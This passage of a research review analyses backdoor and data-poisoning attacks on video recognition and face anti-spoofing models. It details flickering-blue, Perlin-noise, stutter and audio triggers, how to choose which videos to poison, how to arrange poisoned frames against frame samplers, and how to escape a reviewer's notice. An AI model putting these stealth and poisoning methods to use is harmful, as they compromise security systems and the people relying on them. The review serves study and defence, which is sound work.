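The factor stays between 1 − 2Δ and 1, so the trigger only removes blue. At the low point of each cycle, a strength (Δ) of 0.07 cuts blue by 14%, and a strength of 0.3 cuts it by 60%. Removing blue makes the picture slightly yellow.

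Guo and colleagues chose blue because the human eye is less sensitive to it than to red or green. An attacker can therefore make a trigger of a given strength less visible, or use a stronger trigger at the same visibility. They also found that a faster rhythm is harder to see. At 25 frames per second, *T* = 2 gives 12.5 cycles per second and *T* = 8 gives about three. This is probably because the eye averages changes that come quickly enough, and does so at lower speeds for colour than for brightness.

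There is little evidence on how a trigger's speed affects its visibility. In his doctoral thesis, *Backdoor Attacks and Defences on Deep Neural Networks*, Guo (2023) writes that a *lower* frequency is less visible, and that the attacker must weigh this against the greater effectiveness of high frequencies. But shortly afterwards he writes that *T* = 2 is less visible than *T* = 8, which agrees with the paper. Both works base the comparison on sample videos that readers can watch, not on a panel of viewers.

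The wave also lowers the average blue level by Δ over a full cycle, so a triggered video has a steady yellow tint as well as a flicker. The detector might learn either one. Poisoning videos with a constant 7% cut in blue would show how much of the backdoor depends on change over time.

### Choosing the videos that are hard to classify

Making a trigger less visible does not solve the clean-label problem. Guo and colleagues addressed it by looking for videos that were already hard to classify, rather than making them harder, as Turner and colleagues had done with pictures.

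In what the paper calls the outlier poisoning strategy, the attacker trains a substitute detector on the training data and uses it to score how live each live video appears. They then poison the videos with the lowest scores. The ordinary signs of a live face are weak in these videos, so the victim's detector is more likely to rely on the trigger.

To rank the videos, the attacker must see all the training data, or at least a large part of it, whereas an attacker who poisons videos at random needs to see only the ones they alter. A contractor who collects the whole dataset has this access, but one contributor among many does not. The attacker does not need to know the victim's network. In the experiments, both the substitute and the victim's detector were CNN+LSTM models, but the substitute was built on AlexNet, an older image network, and the detector on ResNet18.

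The choice of hard-to-classify live videos may also help a careful victim. If the victim ranked the training set by loss, as Turner and colleagues did, these videos would probably appear near the top. A reviewer who watched them would see correct labels and no obvious trigger, but discarding the most ambiguous videos would remove much of the poison.

Guo and colleagues then added Turner and colleagues' adversarial perturbation to the selected videos, to suppress what remained of their live features. Guo's thesis also tests the perturbation on randomly chosen videos, so the two measures can be compared. With 30% of the live videos poisoned and a test strength of 0.3, the success rates were:

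| Videos poisoned | Without suppression | With suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.9% | 39.0% |
| Hard to classify | 79.2% | 99.4% |

Choosing the right videos helped more than perturbing them, and the combination worked best. But the perturbation has to be small. When Guo doubled its maximum size, the combined method's success rate fell from 99.4% to 62.3%. He suggests that a larger perturbation is easy to detect, so the network learns it instead of the trigger. This lends some support to the same explanation for why Zhao and colleagues' attack collapsed at 100% poisoning.

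### A weak trigger in training and a strong one at test time

The attacker trains the backdoor with a trigger strength of Δ = 0.07 and may activate it with a larger Δ, as long as the rhythm matches. Chen, Liu and colleagues had already used a stronger trigger for activation than for training with blended images, and Bhalerao and colleagues had done so with brightness.

The main experiment used Replay-Attack, a public dataset with 410 live and 1,200 replayed training videos. The detector received 50 consecutive frames of each video. A system that kept only every second frame would lose the flicker completely at *T* = 2. Each cell below gives the success rate at a test strength of 0.07, as in training, and then at 0.3. The poisoning rate is the percentage of live videos that were poisoned, so 30% means 123 videos, or about 8% of the whole training set.

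| Live videos poisoned | Random | Hard to classify | Hard to classify, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% / 5.4% | 2.2% / 5.2% | 2.5% / 5.7% |
| 20% | 2.2% / 5.0% | 16.6% / 48.2% | 5.6% / 25.3% |
| 30% | 2.2% / 4.9% | 52.4% / 79.2% | 63.4% / 99.4% |
| 40% | 1.9% / 6.8% | 74.8% / 97.6% | 80.2% / 98.8% |
| 50% | 6.7% / 27.2% | 92.8% / 100% | 89.7% / 99.1% |

No method works at a 10% poisoning rate, and random poisoning hardly works at any of the rates. The other two methods become effective between 20% and 40%. Suppression lowers the success rate at 20% and makes little difference at 50%, so its large benefit at 30% is not typical. Using a stronger trigger at test time helps most where the model has only partly learned the backdoor.

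These rates are high compared with the 3% that was enough for the luminance trigger with changed labels. A contributor who supplies a few videos would struggle to reach them, though a contractor who supplies all the videos might not.

Clean accuracy was about 99% without a backdoor and stayed there under random poisoning. When the attacker poisoned hard-to-classify videos instead, it fell to between 96% and 98% at poisoning rates of 30% and 40%. Guo and colleagues consider this acceptable because the loss is under five percentage points. The loss is more worrying in a security system, because the error rate rises from about 1% to between 2% and 4%. A victim who knew what accuracy a clean detector could achieve might well notice the drop. One possible cause is that a detector most needs the borderline videos to learn the boundary between live and replayed video, and the attacker has given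 it another way to classify them.

### Other networks and other data

Guo and colleagues repeated the attack on I3D. It worked better than before, even though the attacker still chose the videos with the AlexNet substitute, which matched I3D less closely than it had matched the first detector. With 30% of the live videos poisoned and a test strength of only 0.07, the attack using hard-to-classify videos succeeded 92.1% of the time without suppression and 94.2% with it. Poisoning randomly chosen videos, which had failed against the first detector, succeeded 14.4% of the time at that strength and 91.6% at 0.3.

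The researchers suggest that backdoors are easier to plant in a 3D network than in one based on an LSTM. This is plausible for a trigger that alternates between neighbouring frames, because an I3D filter spans those frames and can compute the difference between them directly. But the I3D detector was also pretrained on a large video collection and used a different learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture.

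It is also unclear how much of the 91.6% comes from the backdoor. A 60% cut in blue is a large distortion, and it might cause even a clean I3D detector to misclassify some replays, as happened with the clean detector in the luminance study. For the ResNet18 detector, the distortion alone can explain a success rate of at most about 5%, because that was the rate when 10% of the videos were poisoned at random. The I3D runs all used poisoning rates of at least 30%, so they give no similar limit.

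Clean accuracy also fell more. At a poisoning rate of 40%, I3D's accuracy fell from 99% to 93.2% with hard-to-classify videos and to 93.9% when the attacker also suppressed features. Both drops exceed the paper's five-point limit for this experiment.

The attack was weaker on MSU-MFSD, a smaller dataset with 165 live and 485 replayed training videos. At a poisoning rate of 30% and a test strength of 0.07, it succeeded 17.3% of the time when random videos were poisoned, 40.5% when hard-to-classify ones were, and 29.8% when suppression was added. At a strength of 0.3, these rates rose to 59.7%, 87.5% and 78.7%. Suppression helped only at a poisoning rate of 40%, where it raised success from 87.0% to 98.2% at the higher strength. Choosing hard videos is therefore the more dependable part of the method.

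### What the reviewer would have to look at

A single frame of a poisoned training video looks normal. It has at most 14% less blue than the original, which a reviewer without the original would probably take for slightly warm lighting. The trigger is the change from frame to frame, so whether a reviewer notices it depends on how the video is played. Playing it at half or quarter speed slows a flicker of 12.5 cycles per second to about six or three, which may be easier to notice.

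A program would detect the trigger more easily than a person would. The average blue level of a poisoned video drops by 14% in every second frame and then returns. Natural scenes rarely change this way, so a plot of the average would probably expose the pattern. The trigger meets the paper's requirement because the threat model specifies a victim who looks at the videos, but it might not pass an automatic check designed for changes over time.

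Using two trigger strengths also means that stealth has different requirements in training and at test time. The training videos have to pass a deliberate inspection, so their trigger must be faint. At test time the impostor faces an unattended camera, and a visible yellow flicker may not matter. If a guard watched the camera feed, the attacker would have to keep the test trigger faint too, and the relevant success rate at 30% poisoning would be closer to 63% than to 99%. Guo and colleagues added the trigger digitally to existing recordings of replays and left the physical version, perhaps with altered room lighting, for later work.

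### Smooth noise and a frozen network

*Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models* (Xie, Yan and Hong, 2022) also treats stealth in training and at test time as separate problems, but its trigger is meant to be hard to notice at test time too. The trigger is a small square of Perlin noise, which is used in computer graphics to generate natural-looking textures. The noise varies smoothly across the square and from frame to frame, whereas the blue trigger changes as abruptly as possible.

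Xie and colleagues showed pairs of videos to 49 students and asked whether the two looked different. The students noticed a difference in 63.8% of the pairs with Zhao and colleagues' square and in 2.5% of the pairs with the noise trigger, about the same as for pairs of identical videos. Xie and colleagues also ran AdvIT, a detection method that uses optical flow to predict a frame and measures how far the real frame differs from the prediction. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation, AdvIT scored 98.5% against Zhao and colleagues' trigger on UCF-101 and 61.3% against the noise.

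The attacker makes small changes to videos of the target class, without adding the noise square, until a suitable average of their internal features matches the features of a triggered video from another class. A linear classifier that learns to put all the poisoned videos in the target class will also put their average there, and therefore the triggered video. Across nine pairs of source and target actions on UCF-101, the attack succeeded 86% to 96% of the time with 20% of the target class poisoned, or about 0.2% of the training set.

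The method assumes that the victim takes a network someone else has trained, keeps its feature layers frozen and trains only a linear classifier on top. The attacker can then calculate each video's features in advance. If the victim retrained those layers, the features would shift and the match might be lost. Reusing a frozen network is a common way to save computation, and a victim may choose it without any influence from the attacker, so Guo and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they call the assumption unrealistic for an attacker who does not control training. Still, the result applies only to victims who train this way. When the attacker prepared the videos on a different network from the victim's, success on UCF-101 fell to 50.5% in the case Xie and colleagues report, compared with 8.6% for Zhao and colleagues' attack.

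## When the attacker trains the model: image triggers succeed (2023)

In the clean-label attacks on face authentication and action recognition, every poisoned video had to keep its correct label. Hammoud and colleagues removed this restriction in a 2023 study, published in 2024 at a workshop of CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. Their attacker is an outsourced trainer, as in *BadNets*, and can relabel any training video. Under these conditions, five triggers designed for still images succeeded 99.3% to 100% of the time on UCF-101, compared with 1.1% for the copied image attack of 2020.

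Hammoud and colleagues write that Zhao and colleagues used the same threat model, but the attacker in Zhao's 2020 study could neither change labels nor run the training. The two studies' success rates therefore can't be compared directly.

### Five image triggers, extended over time

Anyone who copies an image trigger to video has to decide what it does from one frame to the next. A static trigger is identical in every frame, and a dynamic trigger changes. Hammoud and colleagues built both versions of five image attacks:

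| Attack | Static version | Dynamic version |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | A patch in a fixed place | The patch moves to a new place in each frame |
| Blend | A faint picture mixed into every frame | Faint random noise, different in each frame |
| SIG | A sine wave added to the pixel values, which looks like soft stripes | The wave's frequency changes, so the stripes get wider or narrower |
| WaNet | A slight warping of the picture | A different warping in each frame |
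| FTrojan | A small change to two of the wave patterns that make up the picture | Different wave patterns in each frame |

FTrojan uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. It alters one medium and one fine pattern, which spreads a very small change over many pixels.

The main experiments used I3D, pretrained on the video dataset Kinetics-400, with 32-frame clips. The attacker poisoned 10% of the whole training set and relabelled those videos as the first class in the dataset. On UCF-101 that class is presumably "apply eye makeup", which was also the main target in the 2020 study. The attacker put the trigger in all 32 frames of each poisoned clip, in training and at test time, so frame sampling could not remove it. The researchers used UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-Sounds, a subset of Kinetics-400 whose actions can be recognised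 from their sound.

Each cell gives the success rate of the static version and then the dynamic one:

| Attack | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.63% / 99.97% | 98.89% / 99.54% | 99.09% / 99.74% |
| Blend | 99.26% / 99.44% | 86.73% / 95.95% | 97.54% / 95.79% |
| SIG | 99.97% / 100% | 99.80% / 100% | 99.87% / 100% |
| WaNet | 99.84% / 99.79% | 99.61% / 99.80% | 99.09% / 99.61% |
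| FTrojan | 99.34% / 99.34% | 97.52% / 98.69% | 97.86% / 95.27% |

On UCF-101, a model without a backdoor reached 93.95% accuracy, and the ten backdoored models scored between 93.95% and 94.29% on clean videos, so all ten would pass an acceptance test. The largest drop was on HMDB-51, where dynamic Blend lowered clean accuracy from 69.59% to 67.03%. A victim who didn't know what accuracy to expect from a clean model would have little reason to reject that model either.

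Static Blend on HMDB-51 is the one clearly weaker result. HMDB-51 has about half as many videos as UCF-101, so poisoning 10% of them gives the model fewer examples to learn a faint picture from. The dynamic version scores nine points higher, but this doesn't show that change over time helped, because the attacker also replaced the picture with noise.

Hammoud and colleagues conclude that dynamic triggers almost always improve both clean accuracy and attack success. Their results support the claim about attack success but not the one about clean accuracy. Across the 15 pairs of results, the dynamic version has the higher success rate in 11, but it has the higher clean accuracy in only five and the lower in eight. Most of the differences are tiny. The first standard split of UCF-101 has 3,783 test videos, according to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, so a tenth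 of a percentage point is about four videos. Static triggers already succeed almost every time, which leaves the dynamic versions little room to do better.

The attacks also worked on two other networks, SlowFast and TSM (temporal shift module). SlowFast is a 3D network that processes the same video at two frame rates, and TSM is an image network that passes some of its internal features between neighbouring frames. Hammoud and colleagues tested BadNet, SIG, FTrojan and three video-specific triggers on both, using UCF-101. Attack success rates ranged from 98.5% to 99.97% on SlowFast and from 97.8% to 100% on TSM. Clean accuracy never fell more than 0.6 points below the baseline.

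### Stutter, blur and compression faults as triggers

The three video-specific triggers imitate faults found in ordinary videos: frame lag (the video stutters), compression glitches and motion blur. Hammoud and colleagues altered only five frames per clip for blur and compression, and two or three for lag. Success rates ranged from 97.2% to 99.9% across the three datasets.

A natural-looking trigger is useful mainly at test time, since the victim never sees the poisoned training videos but may well watch a video that the model has misclassified. A reviewer will ask how a white square got into the corner of the recording, but will probably assume that a stutter is an ordinary glitch that caused the mistake. Hammoud and colleagues call the Blend and FTrojan triggers generally imperceptible. Li and colleagues disagree about Blend. They blended in the same kind of picture, a Hello Kitty figure,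 at 15% of each frame's weight, and judged it relatively obvious to the eye.

A fault used as a trigger can also occur naturally and set off the backdoor by accident. Suppose a shop's security camera has a poor network connection and its model has a backdoor that responds to stuttering. If any stutter were enough, the model would report the attacker's chosen action whenever the connection faltered, and the owner might discover the problem before the attacker had used the backdoor.

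Hammoud and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen. A direct test would compare the share of untriggered videos from other classes that the backdoored model and a clean model each assign to the target class. The test videos would need to include real stutters, camera shake and compression damage. Clean accuracy gives only a loose indication, because it mixes these errors with all the others and depends on how many faulty videos the benchmark contains.

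On clean UCF-101 videos, the compression and blur models matched or slightly exceeded the baseline's accuracy, while the frame-lag model scored 92.94%, about one point lower, or about 38 test videos. Some of those videos may have contained repeated frames that set off the backdoor, or the drop may be ordinary variation between training runs. Counting how many clean videos the model labelled "apply eye makeup" would help distinguish these explanations.

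The risk of accidental activation depends on whether the model learned to recognise blur and lag in general or only the exact digital effect that the researchers added to a set number of frames. If it learned only the digital effect, accidental activation would be rare, but the attacker would have to edit the video file rather than just shake the camera. If the backdoor did respond to real camera shake, anyone's shaky footage would activate it. An attacker who wants a natural trigger therefore has to choose between one that is easy to produce and one that is unlikely to be activated by accident. A combination of faults, such as two stutters a fixed interval apart, might be a compromise, though the study tried only single faults.

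Another attack provides some evidence that backdoors respond to more than the trigger used in training. Li and colleagues trained four networks to respond to a faint pattern at certain frequencies, and found that patterns at lower frequencies also activated the backdoor in all four, which they call "collateral damage". Their test patterns were still artificial, so the result does not show how often ordinary videos would activate a backdoor.

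### Why the 2020 and 2023 results do not conflict

Hammoud and colleagues present their results as contrary to the earlier conclusion that image attacks do poorly on video. But they tested only poisoned-label attacks, and Zhao and colleagues tested only clean-label ones. As baselines for their own trigger, Li and colleagues put static versions of the same five image triggers into UCF-101 videos. They changed the labels, as Hammoud and colleagues did, but assumed that the victim ran the training, as Zhao and colleagues did.

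| | Zhao and colleagues, copied image attack | Li and colleagues, image triggers | Hammoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Correct | Changed | Changed |
| Who trains | Victim | Victim | Attacker |
| Trigger type | One fixed patch, plus an adversarial perturbation in training | Five image triggers, static | Five image triggers, static and dynamic |
| Extent within the frame | About 1% | From 0.9% (patch) to the whole frame | From a patch to the whole frame |
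| Poisoned UCF-101 videos | About 30 | About 1,900 | About 950 |
| Share of the training set | 0.3% | 20% | 10% |
| Network | I3D | SlowFast | I3D |
| Attack success rate | 1.1% | 83.4% to 99.9% | 99.3% to 100% |

All three studies used UCF-101, so the dataset does not explain the gap. The studies in the first and last columns also used the same network, an I3D pretrained on Kinetics-400, so the network does not explain the gap between those two.

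Control of the training doesn't seem to matter much either. When Li and colleagues let the victim train the model, the patch still succeeded 98.6% of the time. But their data-only attacker had one of a trainer's advantages, because they assumed the attacker knew how the victim would reduce each video to 32 frames and added the trigger after that step. Hammoud and colleagues let the attacker control the training but made little use of that control. They trained with the ordinary classification loss and mostly with a standard library's default settings. Running the training mainly gave their attacker the freedom to change labels and the knowledge of which frames the model would receive.

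The type of trigger can't be the main explanation, because small patches failed in 2020 but worked in the later studies. Li and colleagues used a white square of 21 by 21 pixels, almost the same size as the 20 by 20 square in the 2020 experiments. Changing the pattern from frame to frame doesn't explain the difference either, because Zhao and colleagues did this with a random pattern and it also failed.

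This leaves the labels and the number of poisoned videos, whose effects are hard to separate. The best evidence that labels matter on their own comes from Turner and colleagues' experiments on still images, where a few mislabelled pictures worked far better than many correctly labelled ones.

The video results show the same pattern. Five very different triggers all worked when the attacker changed the labels, but Zhao and colleagues, who kept the labels correct, needed a square optimised to resemble the target class.

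But changing the labels may not be enough if few videos are poisoned. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for their own trigger, which is much fainter than a white square. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on both SlowFast and another network, Res(2+1)D. With 1% poisoned, or about 95 videos, it still reached about 80% on Res(2+1)D, but the other three networks, including I3D, hardly learned the backdoor, even though all the poisoned videos had changed labels and there were three times as many as in the 2020 experiments.

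An experiment could separate the two causes by putting the fixed patch on 30 UCF-101 videos from other classes, relabelling them as the target class, and comparing the result with the same patch on 30 correctly labelled videos of the target class. None of the three studies reports this comparison. The opposite test, with 950 poisoned videos and correct labels, is impossible on UCF-101 because the target class has only about 100 training videos.

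### Comparing poisoning rates

The 2023 attacker altered more than 30 times as many videos as the 2020 attacker, even though the published percentages are 10% for 2023 and 30% for 2020. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the 10% is a share of the whole training set and the 30% is a share of one class. TensorFlow's catalogue lists 9,537 training videos in the first split of UCF-101, so 10% is about 950 videos. The target class has 101 training videos, so 30% is about 30.

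The same conversion puts the other video attacks on one scale. Guo and colleagues used the Replay-Attack dataset, whose two classes allow a much higher rate with correct labels, and the rest used UCF-101:

| Study | Rate as published | Labels | Altered videos | Share of whole training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 20% of the target class | Correct | About 20 | 0.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30% of the target class | Correct | About 30 | 0.3% |
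| Guo and colleagues | 30% of the live videos | Correct | 123 | About 8% |
| Hammoud and colleagues | 10% of the training set | Changed | About 950 | 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 20% of each class | Changed | About 1,900 | 20% |

The success rates do not measure how easily relabelling 950 videos could expose the attack. An average class in UCF-101 has about 94 training videos. After the attack, the target class would have more than 1,000, and about nine in ten of them would show some other action. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that a changed label is obvious to anyone who looks closely at the sample. Here, counting the labels would be enough, because the target class would be more than ten times its expected size.

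At the 20% poisoning rate that Li and colleagues used, the target class would contain about 1,900 mislabelled videos and about 100 real ones. A victim who looked at the class sizes would probably notice, which is a problem for an attacker who can only supply data but not for an outsourced trainer. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what a network will learn than of what a data contributor could do undetected.

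### The soundtrack as a second channel

Hammoud and colleagues were also, to their knowledge, the first to study backdoors in action recognition systems that use sound. Their audio network receives the sound as a spectrogram, a picture with time along one side and pitch along the other, in which brighter areas are louder. The network is ResNet-18, the same kind of image network that Guo and colleagues used for their detector. A trigger in the sound becomes a mark in the picture, which the network can learn as it would learn a patch.

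Some earlier audio triggers were too low or too high for people to hear. Hammoud and colleagues consider these unrealistic because spectrograms usually omit those pitches, so the network would never receive them. They used two triggers within the range of hearing, a quiet tone at 800 hertz and a band of noise between 5,000 and 6,000 hertz. On Kinetics-Sounds, the tone succeeded 96.4% of the time and the noise 96.0%. Clean accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% with the tone and 47.6% with the noise, a somewhat larger loss than most of the video triggers caused.

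The researchers describe both triggers as inaudible, but their evidence is that the spectrograms show no clear marks. The study reports no listening test, and people easily hear an 800-hertz tone if it is loud enough. This tone may be quiet enough to go unnoticed under speech or music but still be audible in a silent passage.

An audio trigger can also be an everyday sound. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, give noise and background music as examples. Hammoud and colleagues suggest breathing, crowd noise, clapping and birdsong, though they didn't test any of them. Such sounds would have the same problem as stutter and blur, perhaps to a greater degree, because ordinary recordings often contain them. Applause at a concert, for example, could activate a clapping backdoor by accident.

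### When one channel is clean

A system that processes picture and sound with separate networks has to combine their outputs. With late fusion, each network scores every class, and the system adds the scores. With early fusion, as Hammoud and colleagues set it up, the networks only extract features. The system joins the two lists of features, and another classifier trained on the joined list makes the decision.

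The researchers took the backdoored networks from the earlier experiments and combined them with clean or backdoored partners, using Kinetics-Sounds. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then the attack success rate:

| Video network | Audio network | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 80.25% / – | 84.72% / – |
| BadNet | Clean | 77.33% / 66.97% | 87.50% / 99.29% |
| Blend | Clean | 79.60% / 75.06% | 86.08% / 98.19% |
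| Frame lag | Clean | 79.08% / 63.41% | 86.08% / 98.19% |
| Clean | Tone | 81.74% / 70.98% | 83.48% / 92.23% |
| Clean | Noise | 80.96% / 77.91% | 83.94% / 93.72% |
| BadNet | Tone | 78.63% / 99.74% | 85.10% / 99.87% |

The type of fusion makes no real difference when the attacker controls both channels. If the attacker controls only one, almost all attacks succeed against early fusion, while late fusion blocks about 22% to 37% of them. The study's abstract states that attacking a single channel is enough for a high success rate, but in their discussion the researchers limit this claim to early fusion.

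Some invented scores show how late fusion helps. Suppose a triggered video shows someone playing the guitar. The backdoored video network gives the target class 10 points and "guitar" 2. The clean audio network, which never learned the trigger, gives the target class −1 and "guitar" 6. The totals are 9 for the target and 8 for "guitar", so the attack succeeds. If the audio network had given "guitar" 8 points, the correct answer would have won by 10 to 9. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they averaged a colour network with an optical-flow network that the trigger hardly affected.

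Research on adversarial perturbations, which alter the input at test time and not the training, also favours late fusion. In *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary* (2020), perturbations lowered mean average precision (where 1 is perfect) from 0.41 to 0.07 with early fusion and from 0.44 to 0.27 with late fusion. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) likewise suggests that more interaction between sound and picture may make a model easier to attack. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) offers the explanation that late fusion mostly shields the clean channel's feature extraction from the attacked channel.

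That explanation only partly fits the backdoor results. In the early fusion that Hammoud and colleagues tested, the two networks also extract their features separately, so the clean audio features are as well protected from the trigger as in late fusion. The weakness is more likely to be in the joint classifier, which late fusion doesn't have. If this classifier trains on poisoned videos, it can learn to let the trigger's features in one channel determine its answer, whatever the other channel contains.

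Hammoud and colleagues point out that a victim could outsource only the video network, which is more expensive to train, then train the audio network in-house on trusted data and add the two networks' scores themselves. The outside trainer would have no access to the audio network or to the step that combines the scores. This would not protect against a supplier who had poisoned both the picture and the sound in the victim's own training data.

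Late fusion gives some protection but lowers accuracy. Without any backdoor, it reached 80.25% accuracy, 4.5 points less than early fusion and slightly less than the 81.41% that the video network achieved alone. A victim who chose late fusion on this dataset would be adding a weak audio network only for safety, and the attack would still succeed about two times in three.

An attacker could probably do better than that, because the study's attack was not designed to beat late fusion. When a system adds raw scores, the network with the largest scores has the most influence, so an outsourced trainer could train the video network to give the target class a very large score whenever the trigger appears. The results hint that the size of the scores matters. Pairing a clean video network with a backdoored audio network gave no more protection than the reverse, even though the clean video network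 is far more accurate than the clean audio network.

The victim could limit this by converting each network's scores to probabilities before adding them, so that no network can contribute more than 1 to any class. With only two channels, a backdoored network that gives its target class a probability near 1 would still outweigh a clean network that gives the correct class a lower probability. If the victim trained a third network in-house, for instance on optical flow, the two clean networks could outvote the backdoored one. Hammoud and colleagues also expect late fusion to work better with more clean channels, but their experiments use at most two channels.

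## Frame sampling and cropping: whether the trigger reaches the model (2023 to 2026)

Hammoud and colleagues added their triggers to frames that the sampler had already picked, and Li and colleagues did the same in their main experiments. In practice, an attacker usually alters a video file, and the victim's software then samples frames from it and often crops them, so the trigger may never reach the model.

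### Ready-made clips and full videos

An attacker can avoid frame sampling and cropping by submitting a clip that already has the length and frame size the model takes as input. Hammoud and colleagues give the example of a system that reduces every video to 32 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. If the attacker submits a video of exactly that length and size, the system removes no frames or pixels. An outsourced trainer knows the required length and size from running the training. The clip also has to match the sampler's step, because a sampler that keeps every second frame would keep only 16 frames of a 32-frame file.

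This works only if the attacker submits the file directly to the system. Hammoud and colleagues note that a victim could require longer videos, and a security camera records whatever length its owner has set. An attacker who can only poison the data normally can't use the shortcut during training either, because the victim cuts the clips from the poisoned videos.

Language models that answer questions about videos can also receive frames either as separate images or in a video file. *EvOrderBench* (2026), which tests whether such models can put events in order, uses separate images because the software that prepares video files may resample or merge frames. An attacker who can submit separate images therefore chooses which frames the model receives, while one who uploads a video file needs a trigger that survives this processing.

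### The odds for a 300-frame video

Suppose a video has 300 frames and the sampler draws 8 of them at random. If the attacker alters one frame, that frame has an 8 in 300 chance (2.7%) of reaching the model. If the attacker alters 30 scattered frames, each draw has about a 90% chance of missing them, and all eight draws miss about 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. At least one altered frame therefore reaches the model about 57% of the time.

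Many samplers take evenly spaced frames instead. Eight frames sampled from a 300-frame video are 37.5 frames apart. If the starting point is random, a run of 30 altered frames contains a sampled frame 30/37.5 = 80% of the time. A run of 38 always contains one because it is longer than the spacing between samples, but the model usually receives only one altered frame out of eight.

A dense sampler takes one window of consecutive frames. A 32-frame window can start at 269 places in the video. From 61 of them, or about 23%, it overlaps a 30-frame run in mid-video, but it contains the whole run from only three. If the run is at the very start of the video, the share that overlap it falls to 11%.

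The same 30 altered frames can do well or badly depending on how the attacker arranges them:

| Sampler | One altered frame, mid-video | 30 in a row, mid-video | 30, one in every ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 frames at random | 2.7% | 57% | 57% |
| 8 evenly spaced frames, random start | 2.7% | 80% | about 40% |
| 32 consecutive frames, random start | 12% | 23% | 100% |

Altering every tenth frame guarantees that a dense window contains at least three altered frames. This pattern works poorly against evenly spaced sampling, because steps of 37.5 frames keep landing on the same few positions in the ten-frame cycle, so the model receives two altered frames 40% of the time and none otherwise. An attacker who does not know the sampling rule can't pick the best arrangement and has to alter more frames to be safe.

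Misses also matter during training. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 30 consecutive frames in 10% of the training videos and relabels those videos, and the victim samples one dense window per video in each pass through the data. On average, 2.3% of the clips in a pass carry the trigger, and 7.7% have a wrong label but no trigger. Over 40 passes, the number Hammoud and colleagues used on UCF-101, each poisoned video would show its trigger about nine times. That might be enough to plant the backdoor, but the mislabeled clips without the trigger would also teach the model errors. A clean-label attack avoids this problem because clips that miss the trigger are still correctly labeled.

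### When the system averages several clips

Sampling several clips from the same video and averaging their results makes it more likely that at least one clip contains the trigger, but it also reduces each clip's effect on the final prediction.

Suppose a system takes ten evenly placed 32-frame clips from the 300-frame video and averages the model's predictions. A run of 30 altered frames in the middle overlaps two of the clips, occasionally three. On a triggered clip, the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to the target class and 0.03 to the true action. On a clean clip, it assigns 0.70 to the true action and almost nothing to the target. With two triggered clips, the target averages 0.19 and the true action 0.57, so the attack fails even though the model strongly favors the target on both triggered clips. The attacker would need at least five triggered clips out of ten.

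Averaging protects less when the model is unsure about clean clips. If the true action gets a probability of only 0.30 on those clips, three triggered clips are enough to change the averaged prediction. If the system averages raw scores instead of probabilities, one very large score could outweigh the rest. The same could happen when a system adds the scores of separate picture and sound networks.

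### What sampling does to a rhythm

Frame sampling can't miss a trigger that is present throughout the video, such as the flickering blue of Guo and colleagues, whose strength follows a cosine wave, but it can change the rhythm of the flicker that reaches the model.

If the trigger dims every second frame and the sampler also keeps every second frame, the sampled clip contains either only untouched frames or only dimmed ones, depending on where sampling starts. About half the triggered clips then contain no trigger, and the rest have a constant slight tint. A model might still learn the tint, but as a static trigger.

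Other periods produce a different rhythm. Suppose the period is 2.8 frames and the sampler keeps every fifth frame. The wave goes through 5/2.8 = 1.79 cycles between kept frames, which is 0.21 of a cycle short of two. Two full cycles would look like no change, so the wave seems to move by 0.21 of a cycle each time and to repeat every 1/0.21, or about 4.7, kept frames. At 25 frames per second, a flicker of about nine cycles per second becomes a pulse of about one per second. This effect, called aliasing, also makes wheels in films sometimes seem to turn slowly backwards.

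Aliasing does not necessarily defeat the attack. If the victim keeps every fifth frame in both training and use, the model can learn the slow pulse and will later receive the same one. The attack is more likely to fail if the sampling step changes. Keeping every fourth frame instead would give an apparent period of about 2.3 kept frames, half the one the model had learned. A slow wave is less affected. With a period of 60 frames, the same change only moves the apparent period from 12 kept frames to 15. In the face-authentication attack, however, fast rhythms had generally proved more effective.

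### Patches under random crops

Cropping is easier for the attacker to deal with. Suppose a system resizes each frame to 256 by 256 pixels and takes a random crop of 224 by 224. The crop has 33 possible positions in each direction, or 1,089 in total. Only one of them contains the whole of a 20 by 20 trigger square in the bottom right corner, and 37% contain at least part of it. A centre crop, which many systems use after training, keeps only 4 by 4 pixels of the square.

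If the attacker moves the square 32 pixels in from both edges, every crop contains all of it. Its position within the crop still varies, so the model has to learn to recognise it in slightly different places. A trigger that covers the whole frame, such as a tint or soft stripes, is also present in every crop.

The crop therefore always keeps a central area of every frame, but a randomly placed window can miss any part of a long video. This suggests that sampling is the more serious obstacle. The 2020 augmentation test, in which success fell from 82.2% to 56.3%, doesn't show which has the larger effect because it reported a single figure for all kinds of augmentation.

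### How many frames to poison

Altering fewer frames makes an attack harder to notice, but frame sampling is more likely to skip the trigger. Hammoud and colleagues trained models on UCF-101 clips with 1, 8, 16 or 32 poisoned frames out of 32, or with a number that varied at random from clip to clip. They tested each model on clips with 1, 8, 16 and 32 poisoned frames. Across these tests, the attack worked best on the model trained with a single poisoned frame per clip.

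A likely reason is that a model trained with the trigger in all 32 frames can learn to rely on a signal that adds up over the clip, so a trigger in one frame is too weak to activate the backdoor. A model trained with the trigger in only one frame has to respond to that frame alone, and extra triggered frames can only help. Attackers had already done the same with trigger strength, training on a faint trigger and activating the backdoor with a stronger one.

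The advice may not hold for every trigger, though. In Hammoud and colleagues' supplementary experiments, the number of poisoned frames was the same in training and testing. These are the success rates of the static triggers on UCF-101, with the earlier 32-frame results added:

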